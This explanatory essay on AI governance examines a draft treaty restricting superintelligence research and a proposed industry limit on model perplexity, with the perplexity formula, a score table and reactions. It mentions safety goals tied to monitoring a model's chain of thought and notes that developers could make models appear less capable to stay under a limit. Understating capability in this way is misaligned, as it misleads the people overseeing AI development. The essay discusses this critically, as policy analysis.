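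Scher and colleagues reply that the current AI race is the greater threat to freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else. They suggest limiting officials' powers, sharing control among several countries, and making the process transparent. Their reply will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but not those who think it is distant or impossible, who would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

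The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people could make a forbidden discovery. The draft estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the company staff would resemble supervising weapons scientists. But a student with one good chip can also discover a new method, and a government that tried to prevent that would have to watch far more people.

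The treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and would let people keep using existing models and build new tools for particular purposes. But many benefits come from general-purpose models. OpenAI says its recent mathematical results began when it moved to a model that was better at prediction in general. The treaty would have prevented the development of such a model.

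The restrictions might also hinder safety research. Article VIII does not exempt it, although the treaty is meant to give safety researchers time. Learning from human preferences, for example, was both a safety technique and an improvement in training, so officials could have banned it under the broad reading.

A ban on better models could also protect the companies that already lead. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while a newcomer could not legally train one to compete. Countries outside the council would live under rules that two powers wrote and could veto. Scher and colleagues say that a small council can act quickly and that other states with influence over AI might join it. Kembery, who has no part in the treaty and wants controls of his own, also worries about entrenchment.

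The draft would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to a state that refused to sign, then allow sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a superintelligence project. The drafters regard the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial success, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside it, but they think a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. A worldwide treaty would answer the objection in *Restricting Dangerous Research* that findings spread abroad, but only as long as nearly every state stayed in it.

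Another objection is that Article VIII relies on a vague category. It asks officials to recognize progress toward superintelligence before anyone knows what such a system would look like, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns against regulating this way. The drafters answer that officials can keep revising the categories. This makes the rule more adaptable but also harder for researchers to rely on. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also have to comply with constitutional limits on restraining speech.

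### Limiting results and leaving ideas alone

Governments or companies could agree to limit how good models may become instead of restricting research. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that AI developers set common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not exceed a limit until they had met a stated safety goal, such as finding a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

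To find the perplexity, engineers take the error that pretraining reduces, −log p for each token, and average it over N tokens of text that they kept out of the model's training:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p,

and the perplexity is e^L. L itself is called the log-perplexity. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, L would be about 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better.

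Pachocki published OpenAI's model scores, which companies normally keep secret. Microsoft then reported a score of its own on the same text. The table also lists e^(−L), a typical probability for the correct token, assuming L uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the correct token | What its developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
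| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.819 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 44% | A score close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0.76 | A later OpenAI model | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | About 50% | Further transformative abilities expected |

Pachocki also fears that AI will soon, possibly in 2027, speed up research on pretraining as suddenly as it sped up mathematics, and that safety work won't keep pace. He attributes most of OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 to earlier investment in research and compute, and only a small part to automation. PYMNTS reports that he did not name a first limit or a date.

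He acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting text for its own sake. The measure misses advances outside pretraining, including reasoning, which greatly improves a model's answers without changing the base model's score. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because no model could predict text perfectly.

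The unknown minimum matters when someone has to choose a limit, because equal steps on the scale may represent very different gains. If the minimum is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error, since its distance from the minimum has fallen from 0.16 to 0.08. If the minimum is 0.40, the same step removes less than a quarter.

Comparing companies is difficult partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If one company splits a page into twice as many tokens as another and their models predict the whole page equally well, the first company's score per token will be half the second's. Microsoft's and OpenAI's scores are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of dividing text and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that the industry may need to report bits per byte instead,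 which is the total error over a text divided by the length of the file. The industry would also need a shared test text, because OpenAI's was its own internal code.

Several people welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Zvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR, who considered perplexity a natural basis for limits. A colleague of hers preferred it to a compute limit because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that the company had little test text. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS.

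The proposal needs cooperation as well as approval. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals, especially Anthropic, and developers of open-weight models would accept a common limit. Anthropic had not published its own scores by the end of November. Zvi urged it to do so, but thought American securities law might prevent it from speaking freely until mid-December because the company had recently sold shares to the public.

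Zvi uses OpenAI's own figures to point out a larger gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar pretraining scores, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed o1 and most of the models that followed. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he doesn't specify them.

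A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable. A company could get a poor score for a capable model by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. In a footnote, Pachocki considers the ability to predict code a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Still, a perplexity limit avoids part of the problem of unpredictable uses. The limit applies to the finished combination of methods, data and chips, including methods not yet invented, so nobody has to guess whether a paper on translation will lead to chatbots. Engineers can also track the error during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit, while they usually discover a model's abilities only afterward.

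But someone has to choose the limit without knowing what a model at that level could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he does not know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Research would also continue under the limit, so companies would keep finding ways to cross it with less compute. If they published those methods, a developer that had never agreed to the limit could use them.
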